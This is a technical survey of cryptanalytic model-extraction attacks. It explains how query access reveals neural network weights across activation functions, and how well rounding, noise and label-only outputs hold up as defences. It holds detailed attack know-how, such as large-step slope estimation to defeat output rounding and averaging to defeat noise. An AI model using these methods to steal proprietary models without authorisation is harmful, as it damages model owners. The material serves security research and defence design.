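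To recover the signs, Liu and colleagues combined the system of equations with the wiggle. They took the signs of the neurons with the clearest votes, used them to fill in the missing equations, and solved for the remaining signs. On the CIFAR-10 network, under their query budget, the wiggle alone made 15 errors in layers two to eight, while the combined method made none. In these tests, they gave the attack correct versions of all the earlier layers.

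Their end-to-end experiments used much smaller targets, with eight hidden layers of 8 or 16 neurons each. With eight neurons per layer, they report recovering almost all the weights, with a relative output error of at most $3.6 \times 10^{-4}$ on 73% of the input space. They describe this as the first end-to-end extraction that runs in polynomial time.

The result is a large advance in depth, but it falls short of functional equivalence. On many of the remaining inputs, the output depends on weights that the attack didn't recover, often because the neurons involved rarely switch on. The networks are also narrow. The one trained on MNIST has 6,728 weights, of which 6,272 are in the first layer and 448 in total are in the next seven hidden layers. In the CIFAR-10 network that Canales-Martínez and colleagues studied, each hidden layer after the first has 65,536.

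### Unknown widths and several outputs

Unlike all of these attacks, the one by Shen and colleagues does not assume a known architecture. It starts by guessing that a layer has one neuron, then raises the guess one neuron at a time, checking each guess against two side effects of the recovery steps.

If the attacker guesses too large a width, the recovered layer has neurons that the target lacks, and the signatures in the next layer end in a run of zeros, one for each extra neuron. The sign test reveals a guess that is too small. With the correct width, exactly one of two opposite steps leaves the output unchanged, as in the example above, but if neurons are missing, the attacker can't keep their values constant, so both steps change the output. The attacker knows to stop on finding a layer whose outgoing weights are the same at every input, which can only be the last hidden layer.

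Shen and colleagues report that their attack worked end to end on a range of ReLU networks, including some with hidden layers wider than the input. Keeping the architecture secret therefore seems to make the attack more work without preventing it, at least for networks that an attacker could extract if the architecture were known.

Abad and colleagues made a more modest improvement, to the accuracy of the signatures. Carlini and colleagues had assumed a single output, but a classifier that returns all its logits gives several measurements of the same jump. Suppose the neuron in the example also feeds a second output, with weight −1. The jumps in the two gradients, placed one above the other, form the matrix

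$$ \begin{pmatrix} 6 & -12 \\ -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -4 \end{pmatrix}. $$

Every row of the matrix is a multiple of the signature, so the matrix has rank one. Numerical error makes this only approximately true, so Abad and colleagues take the signature from the closest rank-one matrix, which combines the evidence from all the outputs. This needs no extra queries because each answer already includes every logit.

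The benefit was clearest in 32-bit arithmetic, where numbers carry only about seven significant digits and subtracting nearly equal outputs destroys most of them. Refinements that use more queries and larger steps could make the estimates worse at low precision, because the attacker can no longer reliably tell whether a step has crossed into another region. The columns of the matrix reveal the outgoing weights of neurons in the last hidden layer, here in the ratio 3 to −1, though Abad and colleagues say this doesn't directly strengthen end-to-end attacks. Their experiments measure how accurately an attacker can estimate signatures, which is one step of an extraction.

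### Conditions for the attack

The published extractions depend on conditions that an ordinary prediction service may not meet:

- The answers have high precision. They needn't be raw outputs, because, as Canales-Martínez and colleagues note, the kinks remain visible in softmax probabilities.
- The attacker can choose inputs freely and change them by tiny amounts, which an image service that accepts only whole-number pixel values doesn't allow.
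- The layers are fully connected. Convolutional layers are a special case of these, but the experiments described here didn't include them.
- The neurons switch somewhere within the inputs that the attacker can send. A neuron that is always off has no effect there, and one that is always on acts as a linear function that later layers can absorb, so the copy can still be accurate on those inputs.
- The activation function has a kink. Leaky ReLU qualifies, but sigmoid and tanh are smooth and have no critical points in this sense.

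## Does an invertible activation make a network easier to recover?

An invertible hidden activation can make recovery easier, because every neuron then affects the output at every input. A ReLU neuron that is off has no effect, so the attacker learns nothing about its outgoing weights until another input switches it on. But extraction doesn't require invertibility. Researchers have attacked networks that use GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU that aren't invertible. The 2023 attack of Canales-Martínez and colleagues also doesn't cover sigmoid, even though sigmoid is invertible.

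### A two-neuron example

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons without biases, and one output:

$$ f(x) = 3\,g(x_1+x_2) + 5\,g(x_1-x_2). $$

Suppose the attacker has already recovered the hidden layer and wants the outgoing weights, 3 and 5. At the input (1, 2), the pre-activations are 3 and −1, so the second neuron is on its negative side.

If $g$ is a Leaky ReLU with slope 0.1, the gradient there is $3\,(1,1) + 0.5\,(1,-1) = (3.5, 2.5)$. The attacker knows the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so they can solve two linear equations for the multipliers 3 and 0.5. Dividing 0.5 by the slope gives 5, so the weights are 3 and 5.

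If $g$ is a ReLU, the gradient is (3, 3) and the multipliers are 3 and 0, because the second neuron contributes nothing here, whatever its outgoing weight is. The attacker can move to (2, 1), where both pre-activations are positive. The gradient there is (8, −2), which gives the multipliers 3 and 5. With ReLU, the attacker therefore needs one more region to get the same answer. If no permitted input switches the second neuron on, its outgoing weight never affects the output, and the attacker doesn't need it.

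Finding another region is harder in deep networks, where the attacker controls the hidden values only indirectly. Canales-Martínez and colleagues trace this loss of control to the first layer, which isn't invertible because its ReLUs never output negative numbers. A Leaky ReLU layer can produce every combination of hidden values if it has no more neurons than inputs and its weight vectors are linearly independent. A sigmoid layer can't, even though sigmoid is one-to-one, because its outputs always lie between 0 and 1.

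Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, prove a local version of the argument. A small input change $v$ moves a layer's pre-activations by $Bv$, for some matrix $B$, and the activation then multiplies each entry by its local slope. With Leaky ReLU these slopes are either 1 or the small slope $s$. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix that holds them,

$$ s\,\|Bv\| \le \|DBv\| \le \|Bv\|. $$

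A leaky ReLU can shrink a movement without erasing it, so it preserves the number of independent directions. ReLU puts zeros in $D$, which can remove directions. Leaky ReLUs alone therefore couldn't cause the loss of directions that Canales-Martínez and colleagues measured in their CIFAR-10 network, although the weight matrices still could.

Leaky ReLU can also create critical points that a ReLU network lacks. Biswas and colleagues give the example of a second-layer neuron with pre-activation $g(x)+1$. With ReLU, the pre-activation is never below 1, so the neuron never switches. With Leaky ReLU of negative-side slope $s$, it reaches zero at $x=-1/s$. For $s=0.01$ that is $x=-100$, an input many services would reject.

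### Where the advantage runs out

If a layer is wider than its input, an attacker can't produce most of its hidden states, even if the layer is one-to-one. With 10 inputs and 30 hidden neurons, the attacker can vary the hidden values in at most 10 independent directions, so within any one linear region those 30 values satisfy at least 20 linear constraints. Measurements at one critical point therefore can't determine all 30 incoming weights of a second-layer neuron.

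Here, an invertible activation makes the network harder to recover. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* points out that typically about half the ReLU neurons are off and drop out of the equations, which leaves about 15 unknowns instead of 30. A ReLU layer can therefore be about twice as wide as its input before the method fails, while a PReLU layer can't be any wider than its input. The researchers confirmed the ReLU limit by running the 2020 code of Carlini and colleagues on a 10–30–30–1 network, which it couldn't extract. The 10–20–20–1 network that Carlini and colleagues did extract is right at the limit.

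Sigmoid and tanh saturate, which weakens the signal in a different way. The slope of tanh is 1 at zero, about 0.00018 at a pre-activation of 5, and about $8 \times 10^{-9}$ at 10. If the second neuron in the example used tanh and had a pre-activation of −10, it would change the gradient by only $4 \times 10^{-8}$. For pre-activations above about 19, tanh rounds to exactly 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, so the computed function isn't invertible even though tanh itself is.

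Leaky ReLU doesn't saturate, but a small negative-side slope magnifies errors. In the example, an error of 0.01 in the second multiplier becomes an error of 0.1 in the weight when the attacker divides by a slope of 0.1. With a slope of 0.01, the error would be 1, on a weight of 5. The effect multiplies with depth. At a slope of 0.01, a signal that passes through the negative side of a neuron in each of eight layers shrinks by a factor of $10^{16}$, about the full relative precision of 64-bit floating-point numbers.

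A slope close to 1 causes the opposite problem. The jump in the gradient at a critical point is proportional to $1-s$, so at a slope of 0.99 it is a hundredth of the jump for ReLU. At a slope of exactly 1, the jump vanishes because the activation is the identity, $g(t)=t$, and the whole network is one linear model. An attacker can copy its function with $d+1$ queries, but no number of queries can determine the hidden weights, because many different hidden layers multiply out to the same linear model. The identity is invertible but has no bend, so the hidden weights are exposed by the bend in an activation rather than by its invertibility.

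### Extracting PReLU networks

PReLU is a Leaky ReLU whose slope is learned separately for each neuron, so the attacker has one more unknown per neuron. The attack in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* assumes a known architecture, 64-bit answers and slopes between 0 and 1.

The signature step carries over from ReLU almost unchanged, since the factor $1-s$ rescales the whole jump without changing its direction. The sign step doesn't carry over, because the 2020 test looks for an input change that leaves the output unchanged because the target neuron is off, and a PReLU neuron is never off.

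The neuron wiggle of Canales-Martínez and colleagues still runs but becomes unreliable, because the target neuron contributes to the output on both sides of its boundary. In the earlier numerical example, the two output changes had sizes of 7 and 1, but with a slope of 0.9 they would have sizes of 7 and 6.4. The researchers tried the wiggle on a 196–100–100–1 network with slopes anywhere between 0 and 1, and it got 14 signs wrong in the first hidden layer and 28 in the second. On a 784–210–210–1 network with all slopes above 0.9, it got 29 and 48 wrong. For two of the networks with high slopes, they raised the number of critical points per neuron from 200 to 2,000 and then 4,000, but the errors remained.

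The two replacement methods find the sign and the slope together. One solves for the neuron's multiplier on both sides of a critical point. For the second neuron in the two-neuron example, the multipliers are 5 and 0.5. The larger belongs to the active side, and dividing the smaller by the larger gives the slope, 0.1. This works only if the layer is no wider than the one before it. The researchers also found no way to refine the resulting slopes, so errors built up in deeper layers.

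The other method splits each PReLU neuron in two, using the identity

$$ g(t) = \max(t,0) + s\,\min(t,0). $$

One half of the pair is active for positive $t$ and has outgoing weight 5 in the example, while the other is active for negative $t$ and has outgoing weight 0.5. The attacker recovers both weights as ordinary weights of the next layer and can refine them with the existing procedure. On a 32–16–16–1 network, splitting reduced the largest error in the second layer's slopes from 0.03 to $6 \times 10^{-8}$ and the bound on the output error from 0.55 to about $10^{-6}$. It also took about 87,000 queries instead of 680,000.

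Neither half of a split neuron is invertible. At any one critical point, the attacker sees only one of the two weights and has to combine evidence from several points, as with ReLU. The better of the two attacks on this invertible activation therefore lacks the expected advantage of invertibility.

The query counts also don't suggest that PReLU networks are easier to extract. For five PReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits, the attack used between 77 and 103 queries per parameter. Carlini and colleagues used 24 and 30 per weight on ReLU networks with the same 784 inputs. The two teams used different code and different targets, so the difference is little evidence about the effect of the activation. The five recovered copies were accurate, with output errors of at most $4 \times 10^{-6}$.

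The attack also works when the service returns only the top few classes with their probabilities. It succeeded on a network with 20 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and 10 classes when each answer included three to ten probabilities. It failed with only two because the attacker couldn't reach enough critical points to recover the slopes.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Slope and Structure Restrictions*, removed both of the main limits, on slope and on width, in an attack that needs only labels. They tested it on several hundred PReLU networks with layers wider than their inputs. Part of their method is a symmetry that they call flip-and-scaling. It probably rests on a simple property of the function. If $g_s$ is a PReLU with slope $s$, then

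$$ g_s(t) = -s\,g_{1/s}(-t). $$

Reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming weights and bias therefore leaves the network's output unchanged if the slope also changes from $s$ to $1/s$ and the outgoing weights are multiplied by $-s$. If slopes may exceed 1, either sign gives a correct copy, so the attacker doesn't need to find the sign. Leaky ReLU doesn't allow this change because its slope is the same fixed number for every neuron.

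### A direct comparison of Leaky ReLU and ReLU

Biswas and colleagues compared the two activations on the same four architectures. They adapted code for a label-only attack on ReLU networks to Leaky ReLU with slope 0.01, and counted the hidden neurons whose weight directions it recovered. The table gives the range over eight runs with different seeds for the three smaller architectures, which they trained on synthetic data. The last row is a single run on networks trained on CIFAR-10.

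| Hidden layers | All layers, ReLU | All layers, Leaky ReLU | Deepest layer, ReLU | Deepest layer, Leaky ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–8–8–8 | 20–23 of 32 | 21–25 of 32 | 4–5 of 8 | 2–5 of 8 |
| 16–16–16–8 | 29–31 of 56 | 31–34 of 56 | 0 of 8 | 0–1 of 8 |
| 64–64–64–64 | 131–141 of 256 | 221–229 of 256 | 0 of 64 | 51–57 of 64 |
| 256–256–256–64 | 499 of 832 | 807 of 832 | 0 of 64 | 58 of 64 |

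The difference is very large in the two larger architectures. It is reversed in the deepest layer of the smallest architecture, where the average is 4.9 neurons for ReLU and 3.3 for Leaky ReLU.

These counts are the best experimental evidence that an invertible activation helps, but they don't come from a real attack. The code read the target's gradients and hidden values, and it used the true weights of earlier layers when working on later ones. A ReLU direction also had to pass a numerical test, while for Leaky ReLU the researchers relaxed the test and kept candidates that agreed well enough with the true neuron, which an attacker wouldn't have. The experiments used only one trained network for each architecture and activation, so some of the difference may come from the particular weights.

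Neurons that never switch on may explain the zeros for ReLU. In the 64–64–64–64 network, two third-layer neurons stayed off at every one of more than 200,000 test inputs. While a neuron is off, no measurement can determine the weights that connect it to the next layer. The numerical test accepts a direction only if the measurements determine it completely, so a couple of these dead neurons could make it reject the whole next layer. Biswas and colleagues consider this explanation consistent with their counts but unproven. If it is right, ReLU protects the network from recovery less than the zeros suggest, because the weights attached to a dead neuron don't affect the output.

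Recovering more directions also barely improved the copies. On CIFAR-10, the attack recovered 97% of the directions for the Leaky ReLU network and 60% for the ReLU network, but the copies agreed with their targets on 58.3% and 56.4% of test images, respectively. Only about 54% of the signs were correct for Leaky ReLU and 53% for ReLU, little better than guessing.

### Activations that aren't invertible

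In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions*, Qi, Lei and colleagues (2026) attacked networks with six activations, using raw outputs in some attacks and only labels in others. Three of the activations are invertible: Leaky ReLU, PReLU and ELU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and follows an exponential curve for negative ones. ReLU, HardTanh (which clips its input to between −1 and 1) and the step function (which returns 0 or 1) are not invertible.

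The step function is far from invertible, since it reduces every pre-activation to a single bit, but a first-layer neuron that uses it can still be recovered. The output jumps wherever $w \cdot x + b = 0$, and $d$ suitable points on that surface determine $w$ and $b$ up to a common factor. The size of the factor doesn't matter, because multiplying $w$ and $b$ by a positive number never changes which side of the surface an input is on.

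GELU and SiLU have neither a jump nor a sharp bend. SiLU is $t\,\sigma(t)$, and GELU is $t\,\Phi(t)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. Both are close to zero for very negative inputs and close to $t$ for large positive ones, with a shallow dip in between. The dip makes them non-invertible. SiLU, for example, is about −0.269 at both −1 and −1.6.

Earlier attacks on smooth activations include one by Fornasier and colleagues in 2019, which used second derivatives, and one by Goldfeder and colleagues, which recovered tanh networks by fitting copies. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) extended the layer-by-layer approach to a broad class of activations that includes GELU, SiLU, SELU (a rescaled ELU) and sigmoid. The attack requires the activation to approach a straight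 line outside a narrow curved zone. It combines higher-order derivatives measured in the curved zone with a comparison of the linear zones on either side.

The two-neuron network shows why these measurements are enough. Let $g$ be SiLU and take the input (10, 10), where the pre-activations are 20 and 0. The first neuron is far into its linear zone and the second is in the middle of its curve. Since SiLU's second derivative at zero is 0.5, the Hessian of the output is almost exactly

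$$ 5 \times 0.5 \times \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & -2.5 \\ -2.5 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}. $$

The first neuron adds only about $10^{-7}$ to each entry. Every row is a multiple of (1, −1), which is the second neuron's signature. Fornasier and colleagues had to separate a mixture of all the neurons, but that step is unnecessary here because only one neuron is curved at the chosen input.

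The rest comes from the linear zones. At (20, 0) both neurons are on and the gradient is (8, −2). At (0, 20) the second neuron is off and the gradient is (3, 3). The difference, (5, −5), is the same jump as in a ReLU network, but spread over a wider range of inputs.

### The sign of a smooth neuron

Neither the Hessian nor the jump reveals the second neuron's sign. GELU and SiLU both satisfy

$$ g(t) - g(-t) = t, $$

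just as ReLU does. Reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming weights and bias therefore adds only a linear term, which no measurement of curvature can detect.

In the example, replacing $5\,g(x_1-x_2)$ with $5\,g(x_2-x_1)$ would give gradients of (3, 3) at (20, 0) and (−2, 8) at (0, 20). The jump is again (5, −5), but the gradients differ from the true ones, so the attacker can determine the sign from the gradients in the linear zones if the other neurons' contributions are known. In deeper layers, separating those contributions is the same problem that made signs hard to recover for ReLU.

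Sigmoid and tanh have a sign symmetry, so the attacker can choose either sign for a neuron's weights. ELU and SELU are easier for a different reason. They curve only on the negative side, so the attacker can tell which side is negative from where the curvature appears.

| Activation | Invertible? | Visible trace of a neuron | Effect of reversing its incoming signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | No | Sharp bend | Adds a linear term |
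| Leaky ReLU | Yes | Sharp bend | Adds a linear term |
| PReLU, any positive slope except 1 | Yes | Sharp bend | None, after adjusting slope and outgoing weights |
| HardTanh | No | Two sharp bends | None, after adjusting outgoing weights |
| Step | No | Jump in the output | None, after adjusting outgoing weights and next bias |
| ELU, SELU | Yes | Curve on the negative side | Moves the curve to the other side |
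| Sigmoid, tanh | Yes | Curve between two flat zones | None, after adjusting outgoing weights and next bias |
| GELU, SiLU | No | Curve between a flat zone and a sloping one | Adds a linear term |

Asselineau and colleagues report that signatures are easier to recover for several of these activations than for ReLU. They also show that an attacker who doesn't know the activation can identify it. This makes sense because the output's second derivative along a line through one neuron's curved zone has the same shape as the second derivative of $g$, up to stretching.

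The practical difficulty is precision. At a pre-activation of 5, GELU's slope differs from 1 by less than $10^{-5}$, but SiLU's differs by almost 3%. The attacker therefore has to move further to reach SiLU's linear zone, and other neurons may enter their curved zones on the way. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack of Asselineau and colleagues needs high numerical precision and may recover only some of the parameters.

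Zhang and colleagues found a way around this for some services that run a network on encrypted or secret-shared data so that nobody sees the customer's input. Such services often store numbers with a fixed number of digits, which wrap around like a car's odometer when they get too large. The wraparound puts a sudden jump into the output even when the activation is smooth. The researchers used these jumps to recover all the parameters of networks with smooth, unbounded activations, including networks with layers wider than their inputs, and they needed much less precision.

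### The property that each attack uses

The attacks on ReLU, Leaky ReLU and PReLU networks use the sharp bend in the activation function. For smooth activations, Asselineau and colleagues use a curve narrow enough to isolate one neuron at a time, and Zhang and colleagues use breaks caused by the arithmetic. Fitting a copy of the network only requires outputs that change when the weights change, and has worked on tanh and Leaky ReLU networks.

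Invertibility is a secondary factor in the layer-by-layer attacks. It preserves signals from earlier layers, which probably explains part of the Leaky ReLU results in deep layers, but it also adds unknowns in wide layers and makes the older sign tests fail. It matters far more in logistic regression, because the invertible function is the last step and the attacker sees its output directly.

Swapping one standard activation for another therefore gives the owner little lasting protection. Qi and colleagues discuss mixing several activations in one network as a possible defence. This would force the attacker to work out which activation each neuron uses, but Asselineau and colleagues have already shown that activations can be identified from the network's answers, so keeping the mixture secret may not help for long.

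## How much protection do rounding, noise and label-only answers give?

Rounding, noise and label-only answers make a logistic regression only slightly harder to extract. They protect deep networks better, because attacks on deep networks depend on tiny differences between answers.

### How rounding distorts the weights

The logit is $z = \ln p - \ln(1-p)$, so its slope with respect to $p$ is

$$ \frac{dz}{dp} = \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{1-p} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)}. $$

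A small error $\delta p$ in the probability causes an error of about $\delta p/(p(1-p))$ in the logit. Rounding to two decimals changes a probability by at most 0.005, which can shift the logit by 0.02 at $p = 0.5$ and by about 0.07 at $p = 0.92$. Each weight comes from the difference between two logits, so errors in both affect it.

The table applies this to the earlier model with $w = (2,-1)$ and $\beta = 0.5$, using the same three inputs, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

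| Decimals | Answers | Recovered $w$ | Recovered $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6225, 0.9241, 0.3775 | (1.999, −1.000) | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.622, 0.924, 0.378 | (2.000, −0.996) | 0.498 |
| 2 | 0.62, 0.92, 0.38 | (1.953, −0.979) | 0.490 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.9, 0.4 | (1.792, −0.811) | 0.405 |

When answers are rounded to two decimals, most of the error in the first weight comes from the answer 0.92, whose logit is 0.058 too low. The logit of 0.62 is only 0.010 too low. The boundary between the classes hardly moves, because all three parameters happen to shrink by nearly the same proportion, between 2.1% and 2.4%. Rounding to two decimals also makes answers saturate sooner, since every logit above about 5.3 produces 1.00.

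### More queries against rounding

An attacker can reduce the effect of rounding by querying more inputs, because different inputs have different rounding errors, which partly cancel in a least-squares fit. Repeating the same three queries doesn't help, because rounding produces the same answers every time. If the attacker queries all nine combinations of −1, 0 and 1 for the two features, fitting the two-decimal answers gives $w = (1.98, -0.99)$ and $\beta = 0.50$. The error in the first weight falls from 0.047 to 0.019.

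An attacker who can adjust the inputs finely can do much better by searching for the places where the rounded answer changes. With $x_2 = 0$, the answer changes from 0.62 to 0.63 at $x_1 = 0.005413$, so the true probability there must be 0.625. It changes from 0.91 to 0.92 at $x_1 = 0.938137$, where the true probability must be 0.915. The logits of 0.625 and 0.915 are 0.5108 and 2.3763, so

$$ w_1 = \frac{2.3763 - 0.5108}{0.938137 - 0.005413} = 2.000. $$

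Each change point gives an equation for the parameters that is as precise as the search. Halving the search range 20 times locates a change point to within a millionth of the original range, so this method takes about 20 queries per parameter instead of one. It works even when answers are rounded to one decimal, because the rounded answer still changes when the unrounded output crosses 0.05, 0.15 and so on.

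Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding on their softmax models. Rounding the probabilities to four or five decimals had no effect on the copies' accuracy, so BigML's five decimals offered no protection. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one that used only labels. The attack fitted the rounded probabilities as if they were exact, so these results probably overstate the protection that two decimals give.

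### Random noise

If the service adds fresh random noise to every answer, an attacker can reduce the error by repeating a query and averaging the answers. The error in the average of $n$ answers falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 in the probability, the first weight in the example has an error of about 0.15 after one query at each input, 0.015 after 100 and 0.0015 after 10,000.

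The attacker should average the probabilities first and then compute the logit. The logit is a curved function of the probability, so averaging the logits leaves an error of about 0.009 at $p = 0.92$ that more repetitions don't reduce.

A service can block this averaging by always giving the same noisy answer to the same input. The attacker can then query slightly different inputs, each with its own noise, and fit one model to all the answers. Adding noise before rounding can help the attacker because it makes repeated answers vary. If the noise is at least half as large as the rounding step, the average of those answers comes close to the unrounded probability.

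*Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds Gaussian noise to the logits and sets the noise level by how much work it creates for an attacker. It scales the noise to the typical gap between the two largest logits and derives the number of repeated queries needed to recover the clean logits at an input. For noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, reaching a precision of $\varepsilon$ takes about $(\sigma/\varepsilon)^2$ repetitions, or 2,500 if $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

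That per-input figure overstates the protection of a linear model, because each query can help measure all the weights at once. To do this, the attacker sets every feature to −1 or 1 in each query and balances the combinations. About 2,500 queries in total are then enough to estimate each of 109 parameters to within about 0.01, which would cost $1.25 at Google's 2016 price of $0.50 per thousand.

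An honest user sends each query once, so cannot average out the noise. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a user whose true probability is 0.62 will often see answers as low as 0.5 or as high as 0.73, and will get the wrong label about 16% of the time.

### Rounding the output of a ReLU network

The attack on ReLU networks that Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov published in 2020 compares answers to nearly identical inputs, so rounding should harm it more. Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja tested this on small networks in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction* (2026). The service ran the model at full precision but rounded each output to a multiple of $2^{1-N}$, where $N$ is the number of bits. The original attack succeeded in eight of nine runs at 64 bits and in none at 32 bits or fewer. At 32 bits, rounding changed the outputs by only about one part in ten billion,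 so it seemed to protect the model without making its answers less useful.

They then designed an attack that takes the largest possible steps instead of the smallest. Within a linear region, the slope in a direction $v$ is the same over any distance, so the attacker can estimate it from two widely spaced inputs:

$$ \text{slope} \approx \frac{f_r(x+Rv) - f_r(x-Rv)}{2R}, $$

where $f_r$ is the rounded output. Rounding adds an error of at most $s/(2R)$, so a step ten times as large makes the error ten times smaller. The attacker widens the step until the output has crossed about 64 rounding levels, and narrows it if a query at the midpoint shows that the output isn't linear in between. The change in slope between neighbouring regions then gives a neuron's signature, as in the original attack.

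On networks with 20 inputs and 10 hidden neurons, the new attack succeeded in all three runs at 18 bits and in none at 16. On networks with 40 inputs and 20 hidden neurons, it succeeded in all three runs at 20 bits, two at 18 and one at 16. Success meant a relative output error below 0.5, which is a loose standard. The best copies at 32 bits had errors of around $10^{-4}$.

At 16 bits, the rounding step is about 0.00003. This defeats most of these attempts while changing the outputs by only about five parts in a million. It doesn't show that 16 bits is safe, because Noman and colleagues also report preliminary successes at 16 and even 8 bits on a network with two hidden layers. Rounding the stored weights instead of the outputs protected the networks much less. The original attack still worked almost perfectly with 16-bit weights, because the network then computes a slightly different function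 but its outputs are still precise.

Larger steps also help the attacker against smooth activations. In a test on a single target, *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) measured second derivatives of a GELU layer and scored how closely the recovered weight directions matched the true ones, with 1 as a perfect match. With outputs rounded to four decimals, a step of 0.01 scored 0.33 and a step of 0.30 scored 0.92, because the rounding error in a second derivative shrinks with the square of the step. But a smooth function's curvature changes over a larger step, which limits how large a step the attacker can use.

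Low-precision arithmetic inside the model has a similar effect to rounding, and many models already use it for speed. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) argues that the published polynomial-time attacks don't apply to the large convolutional networks it targets, which run in 16-bit arithmetic. It attributes this to both the low precision and the shape of the networks, and doesn't separate their effects.

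### Labels from a linear classifier

A two-class label is a probability rounded to zero decimals, so the answer changes only at $p = 0.5$. Lowd and Meek showed in 2005 how to extract a linear classifier by searching for points where the label changes. The attacker starts with two inputs that get different labels, repeatedly halves the segment between them to find a point on the boundary, and does the same along other lines until there are enough points to determine the boundary.

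In the example, (0, 0) is positive and (−1, 0) is negative. A search between them finds the boundary at (−0.25, 0), and a search between (0, 0) and (0, 1) finds it at (0, 0.5). The logit is zero at both points, so

$$ -0.25\,w_1 + \beta = 0, \qquad 0.5\,w_2 + \beta = 0. $$

These give $w_1 = 4\beta$ and $w_2 = -2\beta$. Since the label at (0, 0) is positive, $\beta$ must be positive, but no number of label queries can determine its size, because multiplying all the parameters by the same positive factor leaves every label unchanged. For example, $(2, -1, 0.5)$ and $(20, -10, 5)$ give the same label everywhere.

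Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on their two-class logistic regressions. It took about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most, compared with 41 and 113 when the service returned confidence values. Both figures are 50 times as large because the researchers set their query budgets as multiples of the number of parameters. At $0.50 per thousand queries, the average extraction would cost about $1. An attacker who needs only 99% agreement can use adaptive retraining, which took 827 queries on average. This method trains a copy, queries the inputs nearest the copy's decision boundary, and retrains it.

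Lowd and Meek's method needs inputs that the attacker can vary gradually. It fails when the service converts categories, such as occupations, into 0-or-1 features, because the attacker can't submit a value halfway between two categories. Adaptive retraining worked about as well in that setting as when the attacker chose the features directly.

With several classes, Tramèr and colleagues found that the Lowd–Meek attack did not apply, so they used retraining. On softmax models, 100 queries per parameter gave more than 99.9% agreement. This took 26,000 queries on average and 65,000 at most, about 100 times as many as their attack with confidence values. Line searches could in principle recover the boundary between each pair of neighbouring classes, so retraining may not be the method that needs the fewest queries. A softmax model and a one-vs-rest model with the same parameters give the same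 labels, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one the service uses.

Multilayer perceptrons were harder to copy. With an average of 108,200 label queries, costing about $54, the copies agreed with their targets on 99.16% of held-out examples and 98.24% of uniformly random inputs. This may be good enough for someone who wants free predictions, but it falls well short of recovering the parameters.

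### Labels from a deep network

Within each linear region, a ReLU network behaves like a linear classifier, so line searches can find its decision boundary. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses this in the first label-only attack that aims for functional equivalence. The attack recovers the linear function of each region up to a positive factor, then combines these functions to find the weights. It works only on networks with a single output, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) reports that the networks in Chen and Dong's experiments had at most four hidden neurons.

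This second paper looks for bends in the decision boundary. The boundary is flat within a linear region and usually changes direction where a neuron switches on or off. An input at a bend is therefore both on the decision boundary and a critical point of some neuron. The paper calls it a dual point.

The earlier two-neuron network shows how this works if it uses ReLU and has an output bias of −6:

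$$ f(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2) - 6. $$

When both neurons are on, the boundary $f(x) = 0$ is the line $4x_1 - x_2 = 3$. When only the first neuron is on, it is $x_1 + x_2 = 2$. The two lines meet at (1, 1), where the second neuron switches. An attacker who sees only labels can find both lines and the point where they meet.

One such point doesn't determine where else the neuron switches, but two from the same neuron would, at least with two input features. A classifier with more classes has more decision boundaries and therefore more dual points. With many features, each bend is a flat surface instead of a point, and the attacker has to work out which bends belong to the same neuron before combining them into a signature.

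Suppose the attacker has found the second neuron's signature, (1, −1), and needs its sign. The two boundary lines are perpendicular to (4, −1) and (1, 1). The gradients of $f$ on the two sides are multiples of these vectors, and their difference must be a multiple of the signature. Only multiples in the ratio 2 to 3 satisfy this, so the gradients are proportional to (8, −2) and (3, 3). The first is longer, which suggests that the neuron is active on that side and adds to the gradient. That inference is correct in this example, but contributions can also cancel, so an attacker needs to take a vote over many dual points.

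*Normal Alignment* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference in expected length. Ito and colleagues instead compare the angles between the signature and the two perpendicular directions, which vary more on the side where the neuron is on.

### Which label-only results are end to end?

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues report extracting a CIFAR-10 network with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters in polynomial time. Later papers show that an attacker who saw only labels could not yet have done this in practice. Ito and colleagues note that the sign-recovery experiments on trained models read the network's internal states and computed the boundary directions from its weights. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, add that signature recovery also used information from inside the network, and that the reported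 running time excluded the time needed to group dual points by neuron. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues acknowledge this omission and say that a straightforward version of the grouping step would take weeks of computation.

Ito, Miura and Todo also questioned whether the attack runs in polynomial time. That claim depends on finding enough dual points for every neuron. In an earlier 2026 paper, according to Tang and colleagues, Ito, Miura and Todo showed that if a neuron is almost always on, it can be exponentially hard to find a point where it switches. They proposed cross-layer extraction, which infers the missing weights from the points where neurons in the next layer switch.

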